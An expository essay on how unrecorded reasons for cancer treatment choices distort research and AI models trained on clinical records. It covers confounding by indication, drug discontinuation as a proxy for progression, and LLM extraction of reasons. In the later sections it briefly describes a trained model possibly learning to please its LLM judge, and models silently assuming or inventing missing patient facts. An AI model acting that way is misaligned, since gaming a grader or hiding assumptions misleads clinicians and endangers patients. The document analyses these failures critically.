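The reasons for a treatment decision are easier to find when the patient does not get what the tumour board advised, because someone then has to explain the difference. Several studies have compared boards' recommendations with the treatment patients received. *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions* covers 3,815 cases at the University Hospital Bonn, *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations* covers 732 recommendations for gastrointestinal cancers, and *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients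 with Multiple Myeloma* covers one board's cases from 2023.

| Study | Not followed | Departures put down to the patient's wishes | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riner and colleagues | 11.6% | 38.6% | Figure not given |
| Bonn | 8.3% | 36.5% | The reason, in 10.2% of departures |
| Gastrointestinal cancers | 21% | 16% | Whether doctors followed the advice, in 15% of all cases |
| Myeloma, advice to join a trial | 71 of 104 | Figure not given | The reason, in 59% of departures |

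Patients' decisions accounted for 75% of the departures from the myeloma board's other advice. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, reviewed 85 studies and found that patient preference was also the most common reason for not following a board's advice in the latest ones. One of those studies linked 58.8% of the departures to a lack of documentation.

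Even when a reason is recorded, it may not explain the decision. In *Evidence-based cancer care*, reviewers at an Austrian hospital found that the board itself had made 60 major departures from the guidelines among 579 patients. They attributed 24 to the patient's preference and nine to other illnesses. For another 24, the listed cause was that the board had not recommended surgery, which describes the departure without explaining it.

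Patients' wishes seldom come up while the board is deciding. Wihl, Rosell and colleagues (2021), in *Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care*, observed 30 meetings at a Swedish university hospital and noted what people said about the patients beyond the cancer itself. Participants mentioned whether the patient had other illnesses in 48.5% of the 336 discussions, physical condition in 48.2% and family in 7.7%. They mentioned what the patient wanted in 14 discussions (4.2%).

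At Ohio State, patients' wishes overturned about 4% of the documented recommendations. This figure may understate how often boards miss preferences that matter, because it counts only wishes strong enough to undo a plan after the meeting. It leaves out, for example, a patient who would have preferred tablets but accepted a pump because the board advised it.

### Why reasons go unwritten

The simplest reason records omit why a treatment was chosen is lack of time. In *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark*, 69 observed cases took an average of five minutes and five seconds each. At the French meetings in *Patients' Non-Medical Characteristics Contribute to Collective Medical Decision-Making*, the average was seven minutes. Anyone who tried to write down three options and the arguments against two of them would not finish before the next case began.

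People also leave out what they take for granted. *Team functioning across different tumour types* reports that Swiss boards said little about patients' preferences and other illnesses, although in most cases somebody in the room knew the patient personally. The researchers think that the teams concentrated on the tumour, and that the absence of cancer nurses may partly explain the gap. Clinic notes have the same weakness. The invented patient's oncologist knows about the pump and expects to see her again in a few weeks, so "change to capecitabine" is enough of a reminder, but it doesn't tell a colleague who takes over the clinic why the treatment changed.

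Doctors sometimes choose not to tell patients that they disagreed about treatment. Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues (2016), in *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient*, recorded 35 head and neck cancer meetings and 37 clinics at three centres in the north of England. Team members regularly disagreed about the best treatment, and many thought the patient should not find out. One surgeon said that patients should leave "with a degree of certainty about their treatment".

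In one meeting that Hamilton and colleagues observed, two oncologists disagreed about whether a man needed radiotherapy after his operation. One suggested that the team refer him to one of them if it wanted him treated and to the other if it wanted him observed. The record of such a case might list only a referral and a treatment, without showing that the choice of doctor had determined the treatment. Hamilton and colleagues also saw team members report facts about a patient selectively to steer the discussion, so the minutes may include a fact because it suited one side.

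Riner and colleagues suggest that legal worries may also make some doctors hesitate to record a view that differs from the board's. This is their guess, since they did not interview anyone, but like the habit of writing notes to justify a bill, such hesitation would keep some of the reasons for a treatment out of the record.

Some judgements are hard to record because the doctor cannot fully explain them. An experienced oncologist may conclude from a patient's pace, her colour and the way she sits down that she will not manage three drugs at once. At the Swedish meetings, such impressions came out as remarks like "semi-functional" or "'Bloody' active". Wihl and colleagues counted personal remarks in 11.3% of discussions and consider them mostly irrelevant. That may be too harsh, since some probably reflected a judgement of fitness. Others, such as "Much drama around the patient", sound more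 like irritation, and a doctor whose irritation had affected a treatment would have reason not to record it.

### A stopped drug as a sign of growth

Researchers have counted the reasons for stopping a drug more carefully than the reasons for most other decisions, because many studies depend on this one. Insurance claims show when a patient changed drugs but not whether the cancer had grown, so researchers often treat the change as a sign of growth. *Concomitant Use of Proton Pump Inhibitors and Palbociclib*, a claims study of patients on the breast cancer drug palbociclib, used the time to the next treatment or death in place of progression-free survival, because a patient who starts a new treatment has presumably got worse on the old one.

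POLARIS, another study of palbociclib, makes it possible to check that presumption. It followed 1,250 patients with advanced breast cancer in routine care at more than 100 American and Canadian sites, and collected the reasons for stopping as it went along. Rocque, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world quality-of-life of patients with HR+/HER2− advanced breast cancer*, report why 1,068 of them stopped:

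| Reason for stopping palbociclib | Share | Patients (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer progressed | 60.4% | 645 |
| Side effects | 9.7% | 104 |
| Patient's decision | 8.8% | 94 |
| Patient's physical condition | 3.0% | 32 |
| Finished the planned course | 2.3% | 25 |
| Did not take the drug reliably | 0.8% | 9 |
| Resistance to the hormone drug | 0.3% | 3 |
| Other | 13.7% | 146 |
| Unknown | 0.9% | 10 |

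An analyst who assumed that every patient stopped treatment because their cancer had progressed would be wrong about four times in ten. Some patients recorded under "other" may have progressed, but even if everyone under "other", "unknown" and "resistance" had, the assumption would be wrong for a quarter of the patients. Pfizer makes palbociclib and employed several of the researchers. If that led anyone to record side effects as progression, the true error would be larger.

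A claims study would make a slightly different error, because it uses the start of the next drug as the sign that the cancer has worsened. A patient who stops palbociclib because of side effects, without switching to another drug, does not count as worse until she starts one or dies. If she switches straight to a gentler drug, she counts as worse on the day of the switch, even if her scans are unchanged.

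The size of the error depends on the drug. Arunachalam, Sura and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world treatment patterns and outcomes*, studied 426 American patients with stage 3 lung cancer that surgeons could not remove. After chemotherapy and radiotherapy, 262 of them received durvalumab, an immune drug that patients take for up to a year. Among those who stopped early, 35.8% did so because of side effects, 28.4% because the cancer had progressed and 10.4% because they died. Even counting deaths, as progression-free survival does, the rule would be wrong for about six in ten early stops. Nearly half of the patients on durvalumab (48.1%) finished the year, and a program that did not know the planned length of the course could mistake them for failures too.

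The palbociclib claims study defends time to next treatment as a stand-in because it also reflects how well patients tolerate a drug, which matters to them. *Androgen Receptor T878A and L702H Alterations Define Subsets of Prostate Cancer Patients* had no data on why patients stopped treatment. It used time on treatment because this is among the most consistently available measures in routine data and has tracked progression-free survival in other cancers. Both arguments are reasonable for comparing groups of patients whose drugs have similar side effects, but they don't help much with a single patient, or with two drugs when one is much harder to tolerate.

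Some researchers use treatment dates but avoid the problem by not calling the result progression. *Outcomes among Patients with Mantle Cell Lymphoma Post-Covalent BTK Inhibitor Therapy* warns that treatment dates can make progression seem too early where many patients stop because of side effects, and therefore reports only the time until the next treatment ended. Brugés, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular testing, first-line treatment patterns, and survival*, also reported treatment times without calling them progression, because their Colombian lung cancer registry had incomplete progression dates. Treatment dates were also scarce, and they could calculate time to next treatment for only 124 of 585 patients.

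Amorrortu, Garcia and colleagues (2023) reviewed 40 studies in *Overview of approaches to estimate real-world disease progression in lung cancer*. The studies that inferred progression from treatment changes did not document why the treatment had changed, and none of them tested the method against a gold standard. One of the older studies was stricter, and counted a change of chemotherapy as progression only if a radiology report also showed tumour growth.

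Some AI systems also treat the start of a new treatment as a sign of progression. The pipeline in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses an LLM to find progression in clinical documents, then ends progression-free survival at the first documented progression or the start of the next line of treatment, whichever comes first. A patient who switches treatment because of side effects can therefore be counted as having progressed, even if the LLM has read every note correctly.

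Shahid and Farooq (2025), in *Boosted Random Forests for Predicting Treatment Failure of Chemotherapy Regimens*, trained a model on data from the records company CureMD and counted every discontinued chemotherapy plan as a failure. The recorded reason was progression for only 18.0% of these plans and side effects or other health concerns for 15.9%. The most common entry, at 30.4%, was "change in therapy", another 11.1% had no comment, and 10.3% were ambiguous, such as "MD order". So for more than half of the discontinued plans, the entry restated the decision or gave no usable reason.

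### What software recovers from the notes

Human reviewers set a useful standard for software. Arunachalam and colleagues had trained staff read the charts and accept only explicitly stated reasons. The reason was missing for 0.7% of patients who stopped durvalumab early and for 39.6% of the 164 who never started it. Stopping a drug usually involves a clinic visit and an order to cancel, and the doctor writes something, but there may be no such occasion when a patient never starts. Some of the patients who never started had also died or left the practice. Among those for whom reviewers found a reason, 11.1% had preferred not to have the drug.

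Rejected options are likely to be even harder to find than reasons for not starting. The reviewers knew what to look for because durvalumab was standard treatment, but nobody reading the invented patient's chart would know to look for a visiting nurse.

Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, report some of the most detailed error rates for LLMs on this task. However, they studied diabetes drugs and statins, which lower cholesterol, and used an LLM that newer ones have surpassed. They first used purchase records to identify patients who had stopped buying a drug, then had the LLM search the patient histories doctors wrote over the following year.

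| Task | Diabetes drugs | Statins |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that contained both the drug and a reason | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Extracted reasons that an expert judged valid | 95% | 96% |
| Stated reasons that the LLM found (estimate) | 91% | 82% |
| Cases put in the right category of reason | 81% | 81% |
| Cases where it correctly identified who had decided | 80% | 67% |

The LLM identified stated reasons well, but the notes seldom gave any. It found a reason for about 9% of patients who had stopped a diabetes drug and 2.5% of those who had stopped a statin. A better LLM might sort the reasons more accurately, but would not change these shares much. Estimates of how many stated reasons it found are imprecise, because they depend on one missed reason in 100 notes for diabetes drugs and two in 100 for statins.

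It did worst at identifying whether the patient or the doctor had made the decision. Estonian doctors often leave this out, writing phrases such as "statins - stopped". The same happens in English notes, as in "change to capecitabine". Two medical experts who labelled the same cases also disagreed fairly often, so some of the errors came from unclear notes.

An order also doesn't prove that the patient took the drug. *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes refines glucagon-like peptide-1 initiation* (Varma, Murugadoss and colleagues, 2026) compared prescriptions with notes for patients on semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. After 18 months, 55.4% were still on it according to their prescriptions, but only 42.3% according to an LLM's reading of their notes. The LLM was right about whether a patient was taking the drug in 88.2% of the cases that physicians checked.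 Insurance and cost were among the main reasons for interruptions. The invented patient may not be taking her capecitabine as ordered either, since nobody observes her taking it at home.

In oncology, designers sometimes provide no category for the reason behind a treatment decision. *Leveraging Large Language Models and Survival Analysis for Early Prediction* sorts the outcomes of chemotherapy into progression, toxicity, and death or hospice. The roughly 94 POLARIS patients who decided to stop treatment would have no category. Adding one would be easy, but until someone does, even a reason that a doctor recorded clearly will be lost.

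Finding the right notes is a harder problem. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinicians wrote their own instructions for an LLM to extract facts from patients' notes. The LLM generally interpreted the notes well, but the researchers had no good way to choose which notes to give it. Some tasks also failed because the answer depended on several steps or notes. To find a rectal cancer's stage before treatment, for example, the LLM first had to establish when treatment began. The reason for a change of drug may also be spread across records, such as a nurse's record of a phone call in March and the new order in April.

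### Reasons written afterwards

A more basic problem with extracted reasons is that the notes themselves may be inaccurate. A doctor writing a note after a decision may give a single reason for it when several things mattered, or when the doctor did not know exactly what decided it. An LLM that extracts this reason faithfully then presents it as fact. The error rates above do not include this problem, because the experts checked whether the LLM had extracted the text correctly and could not check whether the text was true.

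The evidence partly supports the objection. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Early discontinuation of chemotherapy in older adults with early breast cancer*, analysed a study that followed 501 women and men aged 65 or over and carefully recorded side effects and treatment changes as they occurred. Of these patients, 113 stopped at least one drug early, and all 113 had had at least one moderate or worse side effect. Despite the careful records, the researchers could not identify the specific reason in each case, because there were often several. A single line in a clinic note is unlikely to identify it either. POLARIS gave each patient one reason, which probably simplifies some of the decisions.

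In the Estonian study, the researchers inferred some of the reasons patients stopped taking a drug. If a patient had stopped buying a drug and a note mentioned that it had caused diarrhoea, they counted diarrhoea as the reason, even if nobody had written that the patient stopped because of it. This is a sensible guess in most cases, but Šuvalov and colleagues accept that some of these complaints may have been coincidental.

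Some written reasons are still useful despite this objection. "Insurer refused, appeal failed" is hard to invent, and somebody can check it against the insurer's letter. A reason is also more credible if the doctor wrote it before knowing how the treatment turned out, and if it explains why the alternative was worse. "Wants to avoid numb fingers because he lays bricks" explains this, but "discussed options, patient agrees" could appear in almost any chart. A model trained on reconstructed reasons would need to distinguish more credible reasons from less credible ones.

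None of the error rates above would detect the problem with the invented patient's note. An LLM asked why she changed to capecitabine would probably answer "stable disease", because those words appear next to the change. The answer is medically plausible, since oncologists often move patients whose bowel cancer is stable from combination chemotherapy to capecitabine alone as a lighter maintenance treatment. An expert checking the answer against the note would mark it correct.

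A program that treats every change of drug as progression could make the opposite mistake and record that her cancer had grown on the day she switched. Many programs would not, because capecitabine is so closely related to the drug in her pump that the switch may not count as a new line of treatment. A program that did record growth would be right about her liver only by coincidence, and would still be wrong about why she switched.

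## What a model learns when the reasons are left out

A developer could train a model to advise on treatment using thousands of records, including the invented patient's. Her example would contain her age, the sites of her metastases, the words "stable disease" and an order for capecitabine, but not the pump or the empty house. Somebody might later add how long she lived.

Developers train models on such records in two ways. They can train a model to predict an outcome, such as survival at one year, from a patient's recorded facts and treatment. To get advice from it, they run the prediction for each possible treatment and recommend the one with the best predicted outcome. Or, without using outcomes, they can train a model to imitate doctors by predicting from the recorded facts which treatment the doctor chose.

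*Enhancing Personalized Bladder Cancer Treatment Through Reinforcement Learning* (Chawla, Garg and Singh, 2026) describes a small example of the first kind, a bladder cancer planner that receives a reward when a treatment reduces the size and number of tumours. Its only data on each patient are the size of the largest tumour, the number of tumours and the treatment history, so it has no basis for withholding a drug from someone too ill to tolerate it.

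When the reason for a treatment is not recorded, a model trained on outcomes may credit a drug with results that were due to the patients who received it. A model trained to imitate doctors instead links their choice to whichever facts were recorded. From the invented patient's record, it would learn that stable disease is a reason to prescribe tablets.

### Confounding by indication

Oncologists usually give harsher treatments to patients who look able to withstand them, and those patients would tend to live longer on any treatment. Statisticians call the resulting distortion confounding by indication, which arises when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome.

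Suppose a hospital treats 100 fit and 100 frail patients but does not record who is frail. The doctors can see who is frail, and they give intensive treatment to 80 of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones. The rest receive a gentler treatment. Fit patients do equally well on either treatment, while frail patients do worse on the intensive one.

| Patients | Had intensive treatment | Alive at one year | Had gentle treatment | Alive at one year |
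|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fit | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| 100 frail | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All 200, as they appear in the record | 100 | 72 (72%) | 100 | 56 (56%) |

The record shows only the last row, where intensive treatment leads by 16 percentage points, 72% to 56%. In fact it helps nobody and harms frail patients. A larger hospital would not solve the problem, because a record of 200,000 patients would show the same percentages and the analyst would only be more confident in them.

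If the records included frailty, the analyst could compare the treatments separately among fit and frail patients. To get a single survival figure for each treatment, the analyst could weight each patient in inverse proportion to how often similar patients had the same treatment. The 80 fit patients on intensive treatment would each count 1.25 times and the 20 frail ones five times, so each group would represent 100 people. Survival would then be 60% on intensive treatment and 65% on gentle treatment.

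The next table shows how many of the 200 patients would survive if the hospital followed each kind of model. It assumes that the imitating model recommends each treatment as often as the doctors gave it to patients with the same recorded facts.

| Who chooses | Frailty not recorded | Frailty recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on outcomes | 120 | 130 |
| Model trained to imitate | 125 | 128 |
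| The doctors themselves | 128 | 128 |

When the records omit frailty, the outcome model recommends intensive treatment for everyone and predicts that 72% will survive. Only 60% do, and eight more people die than under the doctors' own choices. The imitating model does less harm because it can learn only that half the patients get each treatment. When the records include frailty, the outcome model does better than the doctors because it no longer recommends a treatment that harms them for 20 frail patients.

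A model that imitates doctors by always recommending their more common choice would also reach 130 if it knew who was frail, because it would drop the doctors' exceptions. Those exceptions were mistakes in this example, but in a real clinic some would be made for patients like the invented woman, whose doctor had a good reason and did not write it down.

### What adjustment assumes

The usual corrections for confounding are regression, matching similar patients, and the kind of weighting used above. All of them assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. Let A be the treatment a patient received, X the recorded facts and Y(a) the outcome the patient would have on treatment a. The assumption is then

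Y(a) ⫫ A | X,

where the symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". Among patients with the same recorded facts, in other words, the treatment each one got must be as good as random.

Nobody can check this from the record, because it lacks the facts needed to do so. Stoumpou, Bertsimas and colleagues (2026), in *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects*, note that decisions about cancer surgery often depend on fitness, severity and clinical judgement, which routine data do not fully capture. They add that researchers often assume these hidden factors are negligible.

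Some unrecorded reasons for treatment are harmless. If a hospital ran out of pumps for a month and put everyone on tablets, the reason would have nothing to do with the patients' health, and the shortage would be almost as useful to a researcher as a randomised trial. The invented patient's reason is more of a problem because living alone decided her treatment and may also affect how long she lives. Nobody else is there to notice if she becomes dehydrated.

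Comparing cancer registries with randomised trials gives an idea of how often adjustment falls short. In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce 141 trials with matching patients from the National Cancer Database. They compared hazard ratios, which express the risk of death on one treatment relative to another. Without adjustment, the registry's hazard ratio fell within the trial's margin of error in 56% of trials. Adjusting for age, stage, other illnesses, income and other recorded facts raised this to 70%.

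The adjustment did prevent some bad errors. In 49 trials one treatment had clearly improved survival, and the registry data favoured the wrong treatment in ten of these before adjustment and in one after. But of the 92 trials that had found no clear difference, the adjusted registry data showed a statistically significant difference in 57. The typical registry analysis had 6,543 patients and the typical trial 396, so much smaller differences reached significance in the registry, which explains some of the 57. Kumar and colleagues consider patient selection a key cause, and point out that the registry does not record performance status. It also does not name the chemotherapy drugs, so some of the comparisons were crude.

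### Asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be

When the assumption is doubtful, an analyst can do a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the result would change if a hidden factor of a given strength existed. In the invented hospital, an analyst who suspects frailty might ask the doctors how much it matters, and they might say it lowers one-year survival by about 35 percentage points. The analyst still does not know how much the share of frail patients differs between the treatment groups, and so tries several possible differences. The correction for each is that difference multiplied by frailty's effect on survival.

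| If frailty is more common in the gentle group by | Corrected lead of intensive treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 16 points |
| 20 points | 9 points |
| 40 points | 2 points |
| 60 points (the truth in this example) | −5 points |

The lead disappears when the gap reaches about 46 points. People who know the clinic would judge a gap that large to be plausible here.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2016, puts the same idea into a single number. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula as

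E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the ratio of the two risks after adjustment for everything on record. In the example, 44% die on gentle treatment and 28% on intensive, so RR is 1.57 and E is about 2.5. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 2.5 times as common in the gentle group and also multiplied the risk of death by 2.5. Frailty is four times as common there and multiplies the risk by between 2.5 and 3, so it is strong enough. An E-value of 10 would have been much more reassuring. No fixed threshold exists, though, and the number is only as useful as somebody's knowledge of what might be missing.

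Researchers can also test a method on simulated patients. In *Index Date Imputation for Survival Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2025), the simulated treatment has no effect, and a hidden factor influences both who is in the treated group and how soon patients die. The researchers make this factor stronger in three steps. At the strongest step, a patient one standard deviation above average on this factor has about 2.7 times an average patient's odds of being in the treated group and 2.7 times the risk of death at any moment. Any benefit or harm the method finds is an error, and the size of the error shows how much hidden confounding the method can tolerate.

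Stoumpou and colleagues try to estimate the hidden factor itself. They compare each patient who died with similar patients on the same treatment who lived longer, and each patient still alive at last contact with similar patients who died sooner. They use the size of the difference as a score for everything unrecorded, and balance the treatment groups on that score as well as on the recorded facts. In three sets of surgical patients, this brought the result closer to that of the matching randomised trial in all nine comparisons. When they applied the method to data from two randomised trials, where hidden factors should already be balanced, the treatment effects changed little.

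These results are encouraging, but the score comes from the outcomes it later helps to explain. Everyone who died gets a poor score and everyone still alive gets a good one, so luck counts as hidden frailty. Nobody can calculate the score for a patient whose outcome has not happened yet, so an oncologist might learn from the method that intensive treatment is worse on average, but not whether a particular patient is frail.

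### A prognosis model and what it can support

Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence*, trained a neural network to predict outcomes using data from 15,726 patients with 38 kinds of solid cancer who started drug treatment at the university hospital in Essen between 2007 and 2022. The network uses 350 variables, including blood results, diagnoses, muscle and fat measured from CT scans, and 48 variables for the cancer drugs the patient received.

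The model's C-index for survival was 0.762. The C-index is the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly ranks who will die first, and guessing would score 0.5. Among patients with an ECOG score on file, the model reached 0.81 and the ECOG score alone reached 0.67. The researchers also calculated how much each variable raised or lowered each patient's predicted risk, and repeated a smaller version of the analysis on 3,288 American lung cancer patients from Flatiron Health. The variables affected predicted risk in much the same direction in both countries.

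Some of these contributions make no medical sense as causes. Heart failure, gastritis and duodenitis appeared to improve a patient's outlook. Keyl and colleagues suggest that when a doctor has documented a complaint like gastritis, the patient probably had nothing more urgent wrong, which is another case of doctors' recording habits carrying information. The association is sound for prediction, but it doesn't mean that gastritis helps patients.

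The same model also includes drugs, and the mistake is much easier to make with them. For one patient, the researchers' display shows treatment with the immune drug pembrolizumab as a favourable factor. That could mean the drug worked, or that doctors gave it to patients who were likely to do well, and the model cannot separate the two. The researchers urge particular caution about the contributions of treatments, because the treatments were not randomly assigned, and say that such studies will not replace randomised trials.

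The same associations appear in the American data, so they are not peculiar to one hospital. The doubt remains, though, because oncologists in both countries avoid giving frail patients the harshest drugs, which could distort both datasets in the same way.

The model can reasonably estimate how long similar patients have lived when treated as doctors in Essen treat them. That estimate is useful for talking honestly with a patient about how long she may live, or for deciding whom to see more often. It cannot show that a patient would live longer on another drug. Oncologists often give capecitabine on its own to older and frailer people, so a model of this kind may associate the drug with a poor outlook. It may then rate the invented patient's prospects too low because she takes capecitabine, even though she takes it only because nobody can help her with a pump.

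Keyl and colleagues also hope their tool could help doctors adjust the intensity of treatment, but accurate predictions can do harm when used this way. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hospital that wants to give fewer dying patients palliative radiotherapy, which relieves symptoms but has side effects. It reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation.

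An invented example shows why the harm might go unnoticed. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours, of whom 70 live six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast tumours, of whom 40 live six months with it and 20 without it. When the hospital treats everyone, 110 patients live six months. If it then stops treating the patients with fast tumours because a model predicts they will die, 90 do. An audit would still record an improvement in the model's accuracy, because the patients it marked as likely to die now die more often, which raises its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.75.

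The mathematics in the paper covers only simple cases, in which the hospital had previously treated everybody or nobody and the model adds one yes-or-no fact. In practice, though, doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer, partly to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly. A second result in the paper is just as awkward for developers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance do survive. If it is still well calibrated after doctors start to act on it, then using the model has not changed the outcomes in any group. Whether a prediction helps patients depends on what doctors do with it, and a trial that compares care with and without the model can test this.

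### Training on documented reasons

A model that imitates doctors could avoid some of these problems if it learned why a doctor chose a treatment as well as which one. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) tried this at UCSF with 950 colon cancer patients in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*. They trained on 665 patients, used 143 to choose the best version and tested on 142.

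OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first read the oncologists' notes and extracted the first treatment plan, the reasons for it, and any options the doctor had considered and rejected. It then turned the notes into named fields for each patient, such as stage, gene results and ECOG score, leaving out the plan. The model being trained is a version of Llama with eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It starts with a one-line summary of the patient, has five turns to ask for more facts, and must then recommend a treatment.

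GPT-5.2 also acts as the judge. It compares each attempt with the documented plan and reasons, and gives up to five points each for gathering the right information, choosing the regimen and reasoning from the evidence. The total becomes a reward between 0 and 1, minus penalties for badly formed answers and for never reaching a recommendation. The small model makes eight attempts at each patient's case, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. This training does not use the patient's later survival.

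With training, the small model's average reward on the test patients rose from 0.339 to 0.609, which is 18.8% higher than GPT-5.2's 0.512 under the same rules. Much of that lead doesn't seem to reflect better medical decisions. About two thirds of it comes from the penalty for not finishing, because GPT-5.2 ran out of turns in about 17% of attempts and the small model in about 1%. GPT-5.2 asked about 38 questions per patient and the small model 11. The three clinical scores alone come to 0.61 for the small model and 0.58 for GPT-5.2. The small model chose regimens closer to the documented ones, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on reasoning, despite having no training in this exercise.

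GPT-5.2 also scored the answers in both training and testing, so the small model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-5.2 scores highly. Four oncologists who answered 34 of the cases under the same rules averaged 0.573, slightly below the small model's 0.600 on those cases. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as only suggestive because there were so few cases. The oncologists scored 2.9 out of five points for the regimen, so experts working from these fields often did not choose the one the patient's own oncologist had used. Either the doctors differed in their judgement or the fields lacked something that mattered, and the scores do not show which.

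Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstructed record is "an incomplete proxy" for the patient's true condition. Their way of supplying facts adds another problem because it can hide missing information. When the model generates a question, a retrieval program compares the question's wording with the names and contents of all the patient's fields and returns the closest match. If no field exists for the requested fact, the program still returns the closest match, without indicating that the fact is missing.

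Suppose the invented patient were in this system and the model queried it to find out who could disconnect her pump. The reply might be "lives alone", if an oncologist had written that down, or it might be her smoking history. The reply includes the field's name, so a model could detect the mismatch, and the researchers point out that anyone can check afterwards which field the program used. But a model trained this way practises on hundreds of patients without ever receiving the reply "not recorded", although that would be the true answer to many questions an oncologist might ask.

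The choice of cases has a similar effect. The researchers kept only patients with a definite, documented plan, and left out anyone in a clinical trial because those decisions can depend on factors such as whether the trial had a free place. That is sensible, but a patient's treatment may also depend on whether she has anyone at home to help, and no filter will find her case if her oncologist did not record that. They also used only notes by gastrointestinal oncologists, which excludes the UCSF social work notes that helped to predict treatment in breast cancer.

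The judge's instructions give her choice, between CAPOX and FOLFOX, as an example of equivalent regimens, and say a model that picks the wrong one should lose only a little of its score. Both regimens contain oxaliplatin, but CAPOX adds capecitabine tablets and FOLFOX adds a drug given through a pump. The small penalty is fair if only the effect on the tumour counts, but for a woman living alone 90 km from the hospital, tablets or a pump is the only difference that matters.

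### The case for learning from real decisions

Chen and colleagues chose to learn from doctors' decisions because guidelines are only a starting point, and oncologists often depart from them. A model that learned only from guidelines would have no examples of doctors giving up the pump for patients who could not manage it. Trials have a related weakness, since they tend to enrol fitter patients than most clinics treat.

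There is also good evidence that careful researchers can learn about treatments from records. In a target trial emulation, they write down the randomised trial they would like to run, then copy its entry rules, treatments and follow-up as closely as the records allow. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 emulations with the trials they copied, 19 of them in cancer. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.58, and the emulations did not consistently find larger or smaller effects than the trials. Among the 62 emulations that closely matched their trial's design, the correlation was 0.83.

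That is better than the registry results of Kumar and colleagues suggest, though more than 40% of the pairs came from cardiology and 93% tested drugs. The researchers also knew the trial's result before they began, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol, so some failed attempts may be unpublished. Most developers of treatment models are less careful and train on all the patients they have, without specifying which ones to compare.

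In the invented hospital, a model trained to imitate doctors' decisions did less harm than one trained on outcomes when frailty was missing from the records, because the doctors had already taken frailty into account. But imitation copies local habits along with good judgement. Three oncologists had written the plans for 103 of the 142 UCSF test patients, so a model that matches those plans well has largely matched the preferences of three people. If one of them rarely offers chemotherapy to patients over 75, the model would learn that habit whether it reflects good judgement or prejudice. Documented reasons would help distinguish the two, provided they were the doctor's real reasons.

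Comparing intensive with gentle treatment is among the worst uses of past records, because fitness largely decides who gets which. Comparing chemotherapy by pump with tablets is more promising, because doctors often choose between them for practical reasons such as travel and help at home, so the two groups may be similar in health. With a careful check for hidden differences, thousands of records could show fairly well which regimen controls colon cancer longer. They would be a poor guide to which one a particular woman could manage, unless someone had recorded why earlier patients got theirs.

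## What a model does when a fact is missing at the moment of use

Suppose the invented patient's oncologist had asked a model "What should she have next?" before changing her treatment. The record held her scans, blood results and four months of pump chemotherapy, but nothing about her home. Leaving aside the growing liver deposit, the model could have dealt with the missing information in five ways.

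| Behaviour | Possible answer | What the oncologist learns about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Who can disconnect the pump at home?" | Which fact is missing |
| State the gap and give conditional advice | "Continue the pump if a nurse or trained relative can disconnect it. If not, consider capecitabine." | Which fact is missing and what depends on it |
| Decline | "There is not enough information to recommend a treatment." | Only that something is missing |
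| Silently assume a typical value | "Continue the pump." | Nothing |
| Invent a value | "Continue the pump, which her daughter can disconnect." | Nothing, unless the oncologist knows she has no daughter |

An invented fact is easier to catch than an unstated assumption. *When AI joins the table* tested models on tumour board cases of sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue or bone. Two experts found that one model had wrongly assumed the patient had already had surgery, and had therefore recommended the radiotherapy given after an operation. Anyone who knew the patient could see that mistake, but an answer like "Continue the pump" contains no false statement to catch. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes how a model can reach a confident answer by "silently assigning presumptive values" to things it never asked about, while the user can rarely tell what information it lacks.

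Whether a model should ask for a missing fact depends on whether the fact could change its advice, because every question takes time and some lead to tests that carry risks.

### When a gap matters

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a test using clinical scores, which add up points and compare the total with a threshold. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

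Let S_min be the total if every missing item has its lowest value, S_max the total if every missing item has its highest, and θ the threshold. A doctor can decide despite the gaps if

S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ.

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the missing items don't matter. They do matter for a patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, because she could have anything from one to four points. The same check works without a score. The invented patient can have the pump only if she has help at home, so a gap in that information matters. A gap in her smoking history would not change the choice between pump and tablets.

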